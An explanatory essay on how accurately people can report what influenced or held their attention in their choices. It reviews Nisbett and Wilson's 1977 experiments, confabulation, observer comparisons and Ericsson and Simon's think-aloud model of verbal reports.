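# How reliably people can report what they attend to when choosing

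## What is being asked when people explain a choice

An introspective report is anything a person says about their own mental states or processes. People give such reports whenever they explain why they took a job or left a party early, and social scientists have long relied on them. The current dispute over their worth began when the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. The disagreement since then has been partly about evidence and partly a result of the question itself, because "why did you choose that?" can mean several things.

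Suppose a woman called Hanna has to pick one of two flats. One is large and stands on a busy road. The other is smaller, on a side street, and she happens to see it last, in late sunshine. She takes the smaller flat, and when a friend asks why, she says: "It was the quiet." Her answer could respond to any of these questions:

- What did she look at? This concerns where her eyes rested, in the rooms or on the listing.
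- What did she think of? She may have remembered a noisy flat from her student days, or wondered whether her bed would fit.
- What changed the choice? A factor changed it if she would have chosen differently, or been likelier to, had that factor been different.
- What reason justifies it? This concerns what speaks for the flat, whether or not it moved her.
- What does she generally attend to when she chooses a place to live? Here the flat is one case in a pattern.

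Suppose Hanna did think about noise at both viewings, but would have taken whichever flat she saw in the sun. Then "the quiet" accurately describes what she thought about, but not what changed her choice. It is also a good justification if the street is quiet and she sleeps badly. It may not describe what she generally attends to, since she may have lived above a tram line for six years without minding. And she may have looked longest at photographs of the kitchen, only because they came first in the listing. Saying that a factor influenced one's choice is a causal report, which claims more than saying that one noticed the factor or had it in mind.

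Philosophers make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the agent and reasons that explain what the agent did, and treats them as answers to different questions. In its example, Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains what he does. A person can also have a reason in mind without being motivated by it. For example, someone can see two good reasons to hoover early in the morning and act on only one of them.

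It is debatable how far this defends what people say about themselves. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, the philosopher Sandis (2015) imagines a Professor Moody, who believes he marks on merit alone but whose marking follows his moods. In a bad mood, he finds a reference in an essay pedestrian that he might have found imaginative on a better day. Sandis holds that Moody can still report correctly which considerations he acted on. He just doesn't know that his mood explains why those considerations struck him as they did. By the same reasoning, Hanna would still have acted on the quiet even if the sunshine made her warm to it.

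The defence is good but limited in two ways. It covers only considerations that were present when the person chose, so it doesn't cover a reason that first occurs to Hanna when her friend asks. It also gives little help in predicting what someone will choose next. For example, a student who believed Moody's account of his own marking would be puzzled by next week's marks.

Prediction matters in one recent use of such reports, the values card. This is a short statement of what a person attends to in meaningful choices, which a language model writes from an interview. Researchers have proposed using these cards to guide AI behaviour, so a card needs to be right about what the person generally attends to. An interviewee who sincerely answers with a justification, or with whatever came to mind, could still make the card wrong.

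### Where an answer can come from

Hanna's answer has at least four possible sources, and only one of them is introspection in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about one's own current, or very recent, mental states that can't be used in the same way to learn about anyone else's, so seeing in a mirror that one looks angry does not qualify. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, contrast hearing a song in one's head with inferring that it must be playing there because one has been humming it.

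Because introspection is restricted to the present or the very recent past, Hanna cannot introspect her choice a week after signing the lease. She can at most introspect her present memory of it, so memory is a separate source of information that can fail in its own ways. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to grow more stereotyped over time, since people forget some of what was really there and add things that sound likely.

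People also infer their attitudes from what they do, as the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory proposes. *Self-Knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004) gives the example of someone who notices that they are eating a lot of clam dip, sees no outside reason for it, and concludes that they like it. They may have discovered a liking they already had, or they may have invented one, if they are eating the dip because a grandmother keeps offering it. Hanna might make the same kind of inference from having turned down three flats on main roads, and so might a friend who had followed her search.

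The remaining source is common belief about why people choose things, which Nisbett and Wilson call causal theories. They trace these theories to explicit rules (drivers stop because the light changes), a culture's unspoken assumptions, a person's own experience of what goes with what, and, where all of these fail, a similarity in meaning between cause and effect. In their example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On their account, he probably asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, found a plausible answer, and checked only that the people he most dislikes were not there. His answer may well be correct, because causal theories are often true and people who rely on them are often right about themselves.

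A one-sentence explanation can draw on all four sources, and the speaker may be unable to tell which ones it came from. Making a plausible guess can feel just like looking inward.

Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to at any given moment, what they are sensing, and a good deal about their own emotions and plans. They doubt that people know how the things they noticed produced their choice. Their main objection therefore does not apply to a plain report of attention, at least while the attention lasts. But they warn that something vivid to a person may have had no influence on the choice, and an outsider who never noticed it could then explain the choice more accurately. If Hanna spent both viewings listening for traffic, for example, she would be strongly tempted to credit the quiet, whether or not it influenced her.

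### Confabulation, lying and forgetting

Confabulation is a sincere but ill-grounded explanation of one's own choice, given without awareness that it is made up. The philosopher Bortolotti (2017) uses the word this way in *Stranger than Fiction*. Confabulation differs from lying because a liar knows that the story is untrue or unsupported. Most confabulated explanations are false, but a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still be right by luck.

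Bortolotti invents three shoppers to show what the definition of confabulation includes. Each chooses the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says it was the brightest. Sylvia believed this and chose the pair for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings, but she does not confabulate, because she reports her reason correctly. Roberto chose the pair because of its position and came up with brightness only when asked, so he does confabulate. Swati also chose because of position, but she hears "why did you choose it?" as a request to justify her choice, and gives a reason that would generally count in favor of a pair of stockings. Her justification is bad because the pairs are identical, but she did not mean it as an account of what caused her choice.

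These three people all say the same thing, so nobody could tell them apart by listening to them. A false statement about the stockings does not distinguish the other two from Sylvia, because she makes one as well. Even Sylvia may not fully understand her choice because, as Bortolotti points out, the pair's position may have made her believe it was the brightest, and she may not know that.

Ordinary forgetting is a different failure, because the person once had the information and, if they notice the gap, can say that they don't remember. Wilson and Dunn distinguish thoughts that people push out of mind, which the right conditions may bring back, from mental processes that were never open to awareness, which introspection cannot reach. An early question or a good cue may therefore help someone who has forgotten, but neither would help Roberto. Forgetting turns into confabulation when a person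 fills the gap without noticing. Bortolotti's clinical example is Henry, a man with brain damage and a badly impaired memory, who says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. Asked how he then has four children, he explains that he adopted them.

### What an answer can be checked against

To call a report accurate is to say that it agrees with something, and the available benchmarks bear on different questions.

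The most direct way to check a causal report is an experiment in which a researcher changes one factor, keeps the others fixed, and sees whether choices shift. For example, a random half of a group of flat-hunters could see the smaller flat in sunshine while the other half saw it under cloud. If the sunshine half took it more often, then the sunshine influenced choices, regardless of what people said about it. However, this result only describes the group. Hanna saw the flat once, in one kind of weather, and the difference between the two halves cannot show what she would have done in the other.

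Many choices by the same person allow a benchmark for that individual. An attribute weight is a number for how strongly one feature of the options, such as size or price, counts in a person's choices. In the standard model the person scores each option on each attribute, multiplies each score by the weight of its attribute, and adds up the products:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here V is the value of the option, each x is its score on one attribute, and each w is the weight of that attribute. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone whose weights are 0.75 for the size of a home and 0.20 for its kitchen. If scores run from 0 to 1, a home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen has a value of 0.695, and a home that scores 0.5 and 0.9 has a value of 0.555, so this person should choose the bigger home despite its worse kitchen. Researchers work backwards from a long series of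 choices to find the weights that best predict them, then compare these fitted weights with the weights the person reports.

The accuracy of the fitted weights depends on the model. People often take shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, and a model that doesn't allow for the shortcut will make an honest report look mistaken. The usual models also assume that the weights stay the same throughout. In real listings, large flats tend to cost more, so the effects of size and rent are hard to separate. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing options whose attributes vary independently, but the resulting choices are less like real flat-hunting.

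An eye tracker provides a benchmark for what a person looked at by recording fixations, the short periods in which the eyes rest on one spot. A fixation on the floor plan does not prove that Hanna was thinking about it, let alone that it influenced her. If she was remembering an old flat while looking at the listing, her fixations would not show it.

The natural way to check a claim about what someone generally attends to is to look at what they do later. If Hanna says that quiet matters to her in a home, she should choose a quiet one the next time she moves. Wilson and Dunn discuss similar comparisons in personality research, where researchers test whether people's own descriptions of themselves or their friends' descriptions better predict their later behaviour. This evidence takes time to collect and can be interpreted in more than one way. A tight budget could push Hanna onto a main road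 even though she cares about quiet just as much as before, and she might choose a side street partly because she has told everyone that she values quiet.

The other two questions have no such benchmark. No instrument records what Hanna thought of, though an account she gave at the time would be more accurate than one she gave a week later. Facts about the flat and her needs determine whether the quiet justifies her choice, so research on her mind can add little to that question.

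### The observer comparison

Agreement with a benchmark shows that a report is accurate, but not how the person arrived at it. A driver who says "I stopped because the light turned red" is correct, but anyone who knows the rules of the road could have said so without meeting the driver. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the answers of outsiders who have a general description of the situation and the response. Researchers can apply this standard with an observer comparison, in which they collect people's explanations of their own choices, ask outsiders to explain the same choices, and score both against the same benchmark.

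If the outsiders see only a general description, comparing their answers with the person's controls for common beliefs about why people choose. If they also see every choice the person made, the comparison controls for inference from behaviour as well, and an advantage for the person is harder to explain away. Nisbett and Wilson suggested similar controls for reported weights. A stockbroker could state the weights before seeing any of the stocks, or say what weights an average broker would use. They suspected that a broker's guess about a neighbouring broker's weights might predict the first broker's own judgements as well as the self-report did. The comparison should therefore measure how much the self-report adds to such guesses.

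Neither result of an observer comparison is conclusive. When outsiders do equally well, the person may still have had direct awareness, as the driver surely did of the red light, but we no longer need to assume it to explain their accuracy. When the person does better, they must have some private information, but it need not come from introspection. Someone may know from experience that they loathe strangers who slap them on the back. An eighteen-year-old may explain better than a forty-year-old observer why a loud band improved a party, because they hold different beliefs about loud bands. Morris and colleagues raise the same worry about choosing homes. A Manhattan resident might use what they know about Manhattan residents to infer that they themselves would give up space for location.

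This is a serious complication for the theory of introspection. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know what Hanna cares about in a home whether her better answer comes from direct awareness or from her memories of earlier flats. It would matter a good deal to them if an outsider with the same information did just as well, since the outsider could then have answered for her.

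## Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments on explaining one's own choices

By the mid-1970s social psychologists had run many experiments in which some detail of the situation changed what people did, yet the people did not mention that detail when asked to explain themselves. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed these results, added a series of small studies of their own, and drew three conclusions:

- People often cannot report correctly how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or a choice. Sometimes they don't notice the stimulus, or their own response, or that anything happened in between.
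- When they explain themselves anyway, they may not be consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. They may be judging which causes would be plausible.
- Their explanations are sometimes right, but only because a plausible cause happened to be the real one.

Many examples of error are enough to show that people often misreport the causes of their choices. Most of the later dispute has been about whether their correct reports also rest on guesswork, which is much harder to show.

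### Causes that people did not mention

In one of the older experiments, by Nisbett and Schachter, people took a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. Some first swallowed a dummy pill that the experimenters said would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are also symptoms of electric shock. The people who could attribute their symptoms to the pill accepted four times as much current as the others. When the experimenter asked why they had taken so much, a typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the rest heard the theory, they tended to find it interesting and think it was probably true of other people.

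Nisbett and Wilson argue that even if the theory was wrong and nobody blamed the pill for anything, something about the pill instructions still caused the difference between the groups, and the people affected did not mention it.

The psychologist Norman Maier's 1931 experiment went further because it included a false clue as well as a real one. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to tie the ends together. Most missed one solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered past and casually put a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning,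 slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

The one-third of people who correctly named the moving cord may also have been picking the likeliest-looking clue. Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Everyone who saw the twirling weight before the real hint said the weight had helped and the moving cord had not.

Because a spatial puzzle with a trick hint is unlike an ordinary choice, Nisbett and Wilson designed their own studies around everyday judgements. They used little deception and made sure that participants were aware of both the factor under test and their own response. They also admit that they chose the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the studies can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. The attempt to select such situations mostly failed, however, and the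 researchers' own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did matter.

In one of these studies, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Nisbett and Wilson expected the pair "ocean–moon" to make students likelier to answer "Tide". All eight of their pairs had the expected effect, on average raising the share of students who gave the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

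Some of these explanations were probably right. If 10% of students name Tide without a prompt and 20% name it with one, then about half of the prompted students who named it would have done so anyway. The word pair made the difference for the other half, though it could hardly have done so if they had never heard of Tide. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge more generally that the factor they varied may have been necessary without being sufficient, so people may often have been correct to say that something else mattered more.

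When the researchers asked outright whether the word pairs had had any effect, about a third of the students said they probably had. To find out whether these students knew or were guessing, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word:

awareness ratio = people who reported an influence ÷ people whom the cue influenced

Nobody can count the people the cue influenced, so the researchers estimated their number by subtracting the number of unprompted students who gave the target answer from the number of prompted students who did. Suppose 40 students memorise "ocean–moon" and 40 do not, and 8 of the prompted students name Tide, compared with 4 of the others. The pair is then estimated to have influenced 4 people. If 2 students report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 50%. If 6 do, it is 150%, and at least 2 of them are presumably mistaken.

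The real ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence that existed, and for others, many more people reported one than could have been influenced. Even a ratio of 100% would not prove awareness, since the four students who reported an influence might not be the four who were influenced. The measure is also unstable when the numbers are small. If one more unprompted student in the example had named Tide, the estimate would have fallen to 3 people, and the same six reports would have given a ratio of 200%.

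### The four pairs of stockings

The best-known study began as a failed attempt to influence shoppers through the smell of clothes. Under the guise of a consumer survey, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 passers-by which was of the best quality, and then asked why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone said it had not, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or were dealing with a madman. A companion study with four different nightgowns and 378 people also found a preference for items on the right.

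Wilson and Nisbett (1978) gave a fuller account in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior*. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, quote its percentages for the four positions as 12, 17, 31 and 40, from left to right. Among 52 people, these correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people.

| Position | People who chose it | Even split | Difference |
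|---|---|---|---|
| Left-most | 6 | 13 | −7 |
| Second | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Third | 16 | 13 | +3 |
| Right-most | 21 | 13 | +8 |

If position had no influence, each of the four identical pairs should attract about 13 of the 52 people. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as the observed one only about once in seventy tries. To turn an even split into the observed one, at least 3 + 8 = 11 people would have to move to the right. That puts the minimum share of people swayed by position at 21%, though in so small a group chance may account for a few of the 11. The true share could be much larger, because position might have swayed all 52 people in different directions and to different degrees.

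On the smallest estimate, 41 people could have correctly denied that position influenced them. They include 13 of the 21 who took the right-most pair, because those 13 would have taken it anyway. A denial from one of these 21 is therefore more likely to be true than false on the smallest estimate, but probably false on a large one. The study shows that a good number of people denied a real influence, but not which people they were.

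Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, defend the shoppers' reports with an argument that Smith and Miller (1978) first made in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. People usually inspected the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose they preferred each new pair if it was no worse than the one before. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would lead them to choose the right-most. A shopper who followed it would be correct to report comparing quality, and position would affect only the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks liken the original interpretation to claiming that someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. The interviewers did not ask shoppers whether they had compared each pair with the one before, which they would have needed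 to do to show that the shoppers did not know how they had chosen.

The rule cannot explain every choice, because if all 52 people had followed it, they would all have chosen the right-most pair, and 31 did not. It also supports the shoppers' reasons better than their denials that position mattered. A shopper who followed the rule would have chosen whichever pair lay last, so position did affect the choice, through the order of inspection. Viewing order may also have affected the choice of Hanna, the flat-hunter, who happened to see the smaller flat last.

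Attempts to repeat the position effect have had mixed results. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found a preference for the right-most item only in one particular spatial arrangement. They also found that other people could predict this preference with enough help imagining the situation. Nakajima and colleagues describe a version with athletic socks in which the effect appeared only when passers-by were short of time. They also describe a study of supermarkets in southern California in which shoppers preferred the middle. Rodway, Schepman and Lambert (2012), in *Preferring the One in the Middle*, likewise found a preference for the middle when people chose from five identical pairs of socks arranged vertically.

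Nakajima and colleagues found a weak preference for items on the right in Japanese supermarkets. Where identical products filled four rows, shoppers had taken 127, 143, 165 and 181 items from left to right. By the same calculation as for the stockings, position need only have changed 38 of these 616 choices, or 6%. An earlier experiment by Nakajima suggests that one cause is people reaching for the nearest item. The researchers wrapped a blood-pressure cuff around one of each participant's arms, so that the participant picked items from a shelf with the other hand. Participants using their right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and those using their left hand took 63% from the left-most. Reaching for the nearest item is simpler than comparing quality, though people who are judging quality may choose differently from people who are just picking something up. The supermarket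 counts involved no interviews, so they are evidence about the effect of position but not about people's denials of it.

### Causes in reverse and causes that had no effect

In another study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and enthusiastic, and half saw one in which he was rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most of the students who saw the warm version found these attractive, and a majority of those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

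The students in the cold group denied that disliking the teacher had lowered their opinion of his accent or his looks, and said instead that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that these students had reversed cause and effect. On average that must be right, since only the teacher's manner towards people differed between the groups. But a particular student may have disliked him because of his accent, and would then have reported the cause correctly. The students in the warm group denied an influence in either direction.

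People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. In one study, 152 students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students' version included a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it mostly predicted that it would. In another study, a power saw made a noise outside while students watched a documentary, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had not. When the picture was blurred instead, which also had no effect on the ratings, most students correctly said so. Nisbett and Wilson call this the only reasonably accurate set of reports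 from their demonstrations.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that such answers may reflect what participants thought the experimenter wanted to hear. The film study is open to this objection, since the experimenter apologised for the poor viewing conditions and then asked whether they had affected the ratings. Nisbett and Wilson accept that what participants thought was expected of them may have contributed to these results, and that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. The word-pair study is harder to dismiss this way, because there is nothing embarrassing about the word "ocean" bringing Tide to mind, yet the students still preferred other reasons.

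### People compared with observers

Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, ran the study that bears most directly on guesswork. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details independently: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had a superb academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then said how each detail had influenced each judgement. Observers who had never seen the file instead answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence how much they liked that person.

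The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no agreement, and a negative figure means one set of numbers tended to rise as the other fell.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson had expected this, because the culture has clear ideas about what should count as a sign of intelligence. Neither group was accurate on the other three judgements, but the two groups still agreed. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both had drawn on the same widely held beliefs.

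These correlations are imprecise because each is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.14 from five pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.91. The evidence that readers and observers agreed closely on all four judgements is therefore much stronger than the evidence that readers were inaccurate on three of them.

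Smith and Miller also objected, on statistical grounds, that averages cannot show whether individuals know what influenced them. Suppose the spilled coffee made half of the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every reader reported her own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, and the analysis would miss the readers' insight. Smith and Miller obtained the data and compared each woman's ratings with her own reports. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) reports that the correlations were small but significant, and that women who called a detail influential tended to give ratings above the average for that detail. This is evidence that the reports contained something personal, but it may not be evidence of introspection, because a reader who noticed that she had given a high rating could have inferred that the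 attractive details must have influenced her.

Smith and Miller also argued that no result could disprove the theory. Nisbett and Wilson could treat a wrong report as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, and a right one as a lucky application of a common belief. The objection is fair to much of the 1977 paper, but the comparison with observers answers part of it. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would generally be no more accurate about themselves than observers are, and evidence could show that prediction to be false. They weakened it by allowing that private knowledge may sometimes make a person more accurate. Such a case would therefore count against their claim about accuracy, but not against their claim about introspection.

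Several critics also thought the experiments unfair because each participant saw only one version of the situation, when even the researchers could discover an effect only by comparing the groups. Nisbett and his colleague Lee Ross replied in 1980 that people face the same limit in everyday life, since a student meets a warm teacher or a cold one, but never the same teacher in both versions. They are right about single choices. But a person who says what they usually look for in a home or a friend has many occasions to compare, and the 1977 experiments did not test reports of that kind.

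The psychologist Peter White ran such a test in 1980. His participants rated how much they liked each of 32 fictitious people and said how much each item of information had affected their ratings. Because everyone saw the items in many combinations, White could calculate each item's actual effect on each person's ratings. Participants who reported immediately after each judgement were more accurate on three of the five traits than those who reported a week later. This advantage disappeared when White analysed averages across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done.

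*A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed White's data and reported a new experiment with 51 students. Neither gave evidence that memory of the events had made people's reports more accurate. MacCoun had already run a similar experiment in which people's reports were significantly accurate, but no more accurate immediately than after a week. This may be because people rely on lasting beliefs about their own tastes rather than on a memory of each judgement. In 1988 White published *Knowing More About What We Can Tell*, a review of introspective access and the accuracy of causal reports ten years on.

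A stronger challenge, described by MacCoun, came from Wright and Rip in 1981. They had 140 high-school students and their parents rank 32 hypothetical colleges. Each person then rated the colleges' features as they had used them in their own ranking, and estimated the other two family members' ratings. People were significantly more accurate about themselves than their relatives were. This was a demanding comparison, since the relatives had done the same task and had known the person for years. In a second experiment, however, people who had relied on features that others tend to ignore gave less accurate reports, which would be expected if common beliefs had shaped their answers.

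Studies of mood have found less accurate self-reports. In a study by Weiss and Brown, women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. Their later estimates of what had affected their mood differed widely from the influences that the researchers calculated, and observers' estimates were almost identical to the women's. Wilson and two colleagues obtained similar results in 1982. One possible reason for the difference is that people rank colleges deliberately, with the relevant features laid out on paper, whereas moods arise without any such list.

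Newell and Shanks, citing Wright and Rip among others, argue that it is far too strong to say that observers do as well as the person. The college study supports this view. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, a commentary on their article, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) warn against concluding from this that unconscious influences do not exist. People can do better than observers and still miss much of what influences their choices.

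### When a causal report is likely to be right

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their responses accurately under some conditions. The real cause must come readily to mind when the person is asked, it must be a plausible cause of the response, and there must be few other plausible causes that had no effect. For example, if a stranger walks up to someone, strikes them and leaves, the victim will know why they dislike the stranger. Clear rules also make reports more accurate. University admissions officers can describe fairly well how they weigh an application because they have learned how they are supposed to weigh it. This may also be why studies of experts found at least some agreement between the weights they reported and the weights they used.

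Errors are more likely under the opposite conditions. After a delay, people can forget the real cause. When asked about an object, they attend to its features rather than its surroundings. They rarely think of order, position or contrast with the previous item as reasons for liking something, because such reasons seem absurd. They also tend to overlook things that did not happen, such as a friendly remark nobody made, and tone of voice and posture, which they have few words to describe. Finally, they look for causes as big as the effect. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked a hot bedroom.

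These conditions are hard for a listener to apply, because most of them concern the real cause, which is what the listener is trying to find out. Hanna would say "It was the quiet" whether her choice was changed by the quiet or by something else, such as the sunshine or the order of the viewings. Her answer meets all the conditions in the first case and none of the important ones in the second. A listener can still check how long ago she chose and how many plausible reasons were available to her.

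### What the paper grants about attention

In a passage headed "Confusion Between Content and Process", Nisbett and Wilson concede that a person knows "the focus of his attention at any given point in time", along with their current sensations and facts about their own history. They are a little more guarded about emotions, evaluations and plans, saying that almost all psychologists and philosophers would credit the person with knowledge at least quantitatively superior to an observer's. A page later, they add that a person may also know whether they were attending to a particular stimulus or pursuing a particular intention in the past.

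Nisbett and Wilson call all of this content. Process is the mental work that turns content into a judgement or a choice, and they think people mistake one for the other. When an acquaintance of theirs was asked how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name, he said he knew exactly how. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But that was an intermediate result, and he still could not say how the uncle's name had come to him. Similarly, Maier's professor probably did picture monkeys, and the image may even have helped him without being the process that solved the problem.

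Smith and Miller found the distinction between content and process circular, since any accurate report can be classed as "content" and any inaccurate one as "process". White added that every process breaks down into smaller ones. These criticisms have some force against a general theory, but they matter less for attention, which Nisbett and Wilson listed in advance among the things people know.

The concession is an assumption, because none of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies measured what people attended to and compared it with what they said. It also concerns attention at a given moment, so it doesn't automatically extend to a summary of an entire choice, still less to a statement of what someone generally attends to. Both kinds of report rely on memory, and one experiment in their review shows how badly memory can fail. Goethals and Reckman had high-school students who supported busing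 for racial integration discuss it with a persuasive opponent, and most of them changed sides. When the students were asked to recall their original opinions, and reminded that the experimenters had these on file, the opinions they recalled were, on average, against busing.

A correct report of attention also doesn't establish what caused a choice. In a 1975 study by W. R. Wilson, a different psychologist from Nisbett's co-author, people followed a voice in one ear while sequences of tones played in the other. They reported hearing nothing in the second ear and could not tell the old tones from new ones at better than chance, yet they liked the old ones more. A participant who said "I was listening to the voice" would be describing their attention correctly but leaving out something that had affected what they liked.

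*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy* on the stocking study, argues that sceptics about introspection wrongly take its target to be the psychological causes of a mental process rather than the process itself, and that they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. On this view, a shopper might be well aware of comparing two pairs of stockings for sheerness but have no idea why the second seemed better. The criticism fits the experiments closely. Nisbett and Ross later described the question as whether a person knows that a response is "functionally related" to a stimulus, which is a question about causes, and the interviewers questioned shoppers after they had chosen.

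Accepting this argument makes introspection more trustworthy, but only by limiting what people are expected to report from it. It doesn't help a friend who wants to know what changed Hanna's choice, since she could never have learned that by introspection. A friend who asks only what she was attending to can still rely on Nisbett and Wilson's concession, provided they ask in time. None of the 1977 studies asked this in time. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that testing whether people could ever report a process accurately would involve interrupting them during it, alerting them to watch their own thinking, or coaching them in how to introspect. They considered such procedures theoretically interesting but too far from ordinary life. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon, in their 1980 reply, took more interest in what people can say while they are still working on a task.

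## Thinking aloud while choosing

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) began by asking what information a person has available at the moment of answering, a question Nisbett and Wilson had largely left aside. They answered it with a model of memory, which they kept simple so that psychologists with different theories could accept it.

In the model, people recognise familiar things using long-term memory, which is vast and lasting but slow to search. Recognition takes about a tenth of a second or less, and only its result reaches short-term memory. Short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items at once, and new items can push out old ones. The person is attending to these few items. Some of them leave a trace in long-term memory, but storing a new combination takes eight to ten seconds, so much is lost. To report a thought, a person must have it in short-term memory,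 either because it is still there or because they have just retrieved it.

Someone who adds 3 and 4 can report the two numbers and the answer but nothing in between, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can also report intermediate results, such as 315 for 7 times 45. With enough practice, the intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so people can't report them. An estate agent who has visited thousands of flats, for example, may think "damp" at the front door and be unable to say how they knew.

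Ericsson and Simon also distinguish three levels of speaking, which they expect to affect thought differently. Hanna, the flat-hunter, could speak at any of them:

- At Level 1, the thought is already in words and she only has to voice it, as when she reads a rent to herself and says the number.
- At Level 2, the thought is an image or something else without words, and she has to translate it. She pictures her bed against a wall and says "doesn't fit". This may slow her down, but it should not change what she thinks of next.
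- At Level 3, she has to do more with the thought before she speaks, such as checking whether it is the kind the researcher asked for, or finding a reason for it. She may then attend to things she would otherwise have ignored, which can change the course of her thinking.

Thinking aloud means speaking at the first two levels. A person who explains as they go is at the third.

The model is somewhat circular, since Ericsson and Simon use "attended to" and "stored in short-term memory" more or less as synonyms. They therefore need evidence from behaviour that reports are accurate. In one experiment they cite, by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule before sorting each of a long series of cards. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. The agreement is impressive, but stating a simple rule and then following it is much easier than reporting how one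 weighs up a home.

### What the 1977 questions asked for

Ericsson and Simon accept most of the findings in Nisbett and Wilson's review. They object that the researchers mostly asked participants for information they had never attended to or no longer had in memory, so the participants had to infer an answer.

Some questions required comparisons that nobody had made, since each participant had seen only one version of the situation. For example, people who were asked how they would have reacted to a story without a certain passage could only imagine their reaction. Other questions invited speculation. Researchers asked participants who had accepted strong electric shocks, "Why do you suppose you did?" In most of the studies, the researchers also asked too late for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory.

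The model may also explain why most people in Maier's two-cord experiment didn't mention the swinging cord. A thought that leads straight to a solution may stay in short-term memory too briefly for the person to report it. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the cord, and that only people who described the solution as arriving all at once left it out.

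This defence helps explain the errors, but the answers are still inaccurate. Ericsson and Simon admit they can only speculate about what the participants attended to, because the studies did not record it.

General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" also invite inference. Ericsson and Simon say that a person may answer by recalling a procedure they know, generalising from a few occasions they remember, doing a task again and watching themselves, or describing how one ought to do it. They also rank the evidence from different kinds of question. A "yes" to "Did you think about noise?" is weak evidence, because the question itself mentioned noise. The evidence is stronger if the person mentions noise in reply to an open question, and stronger still if they mention it unprompted while describing what they thought.

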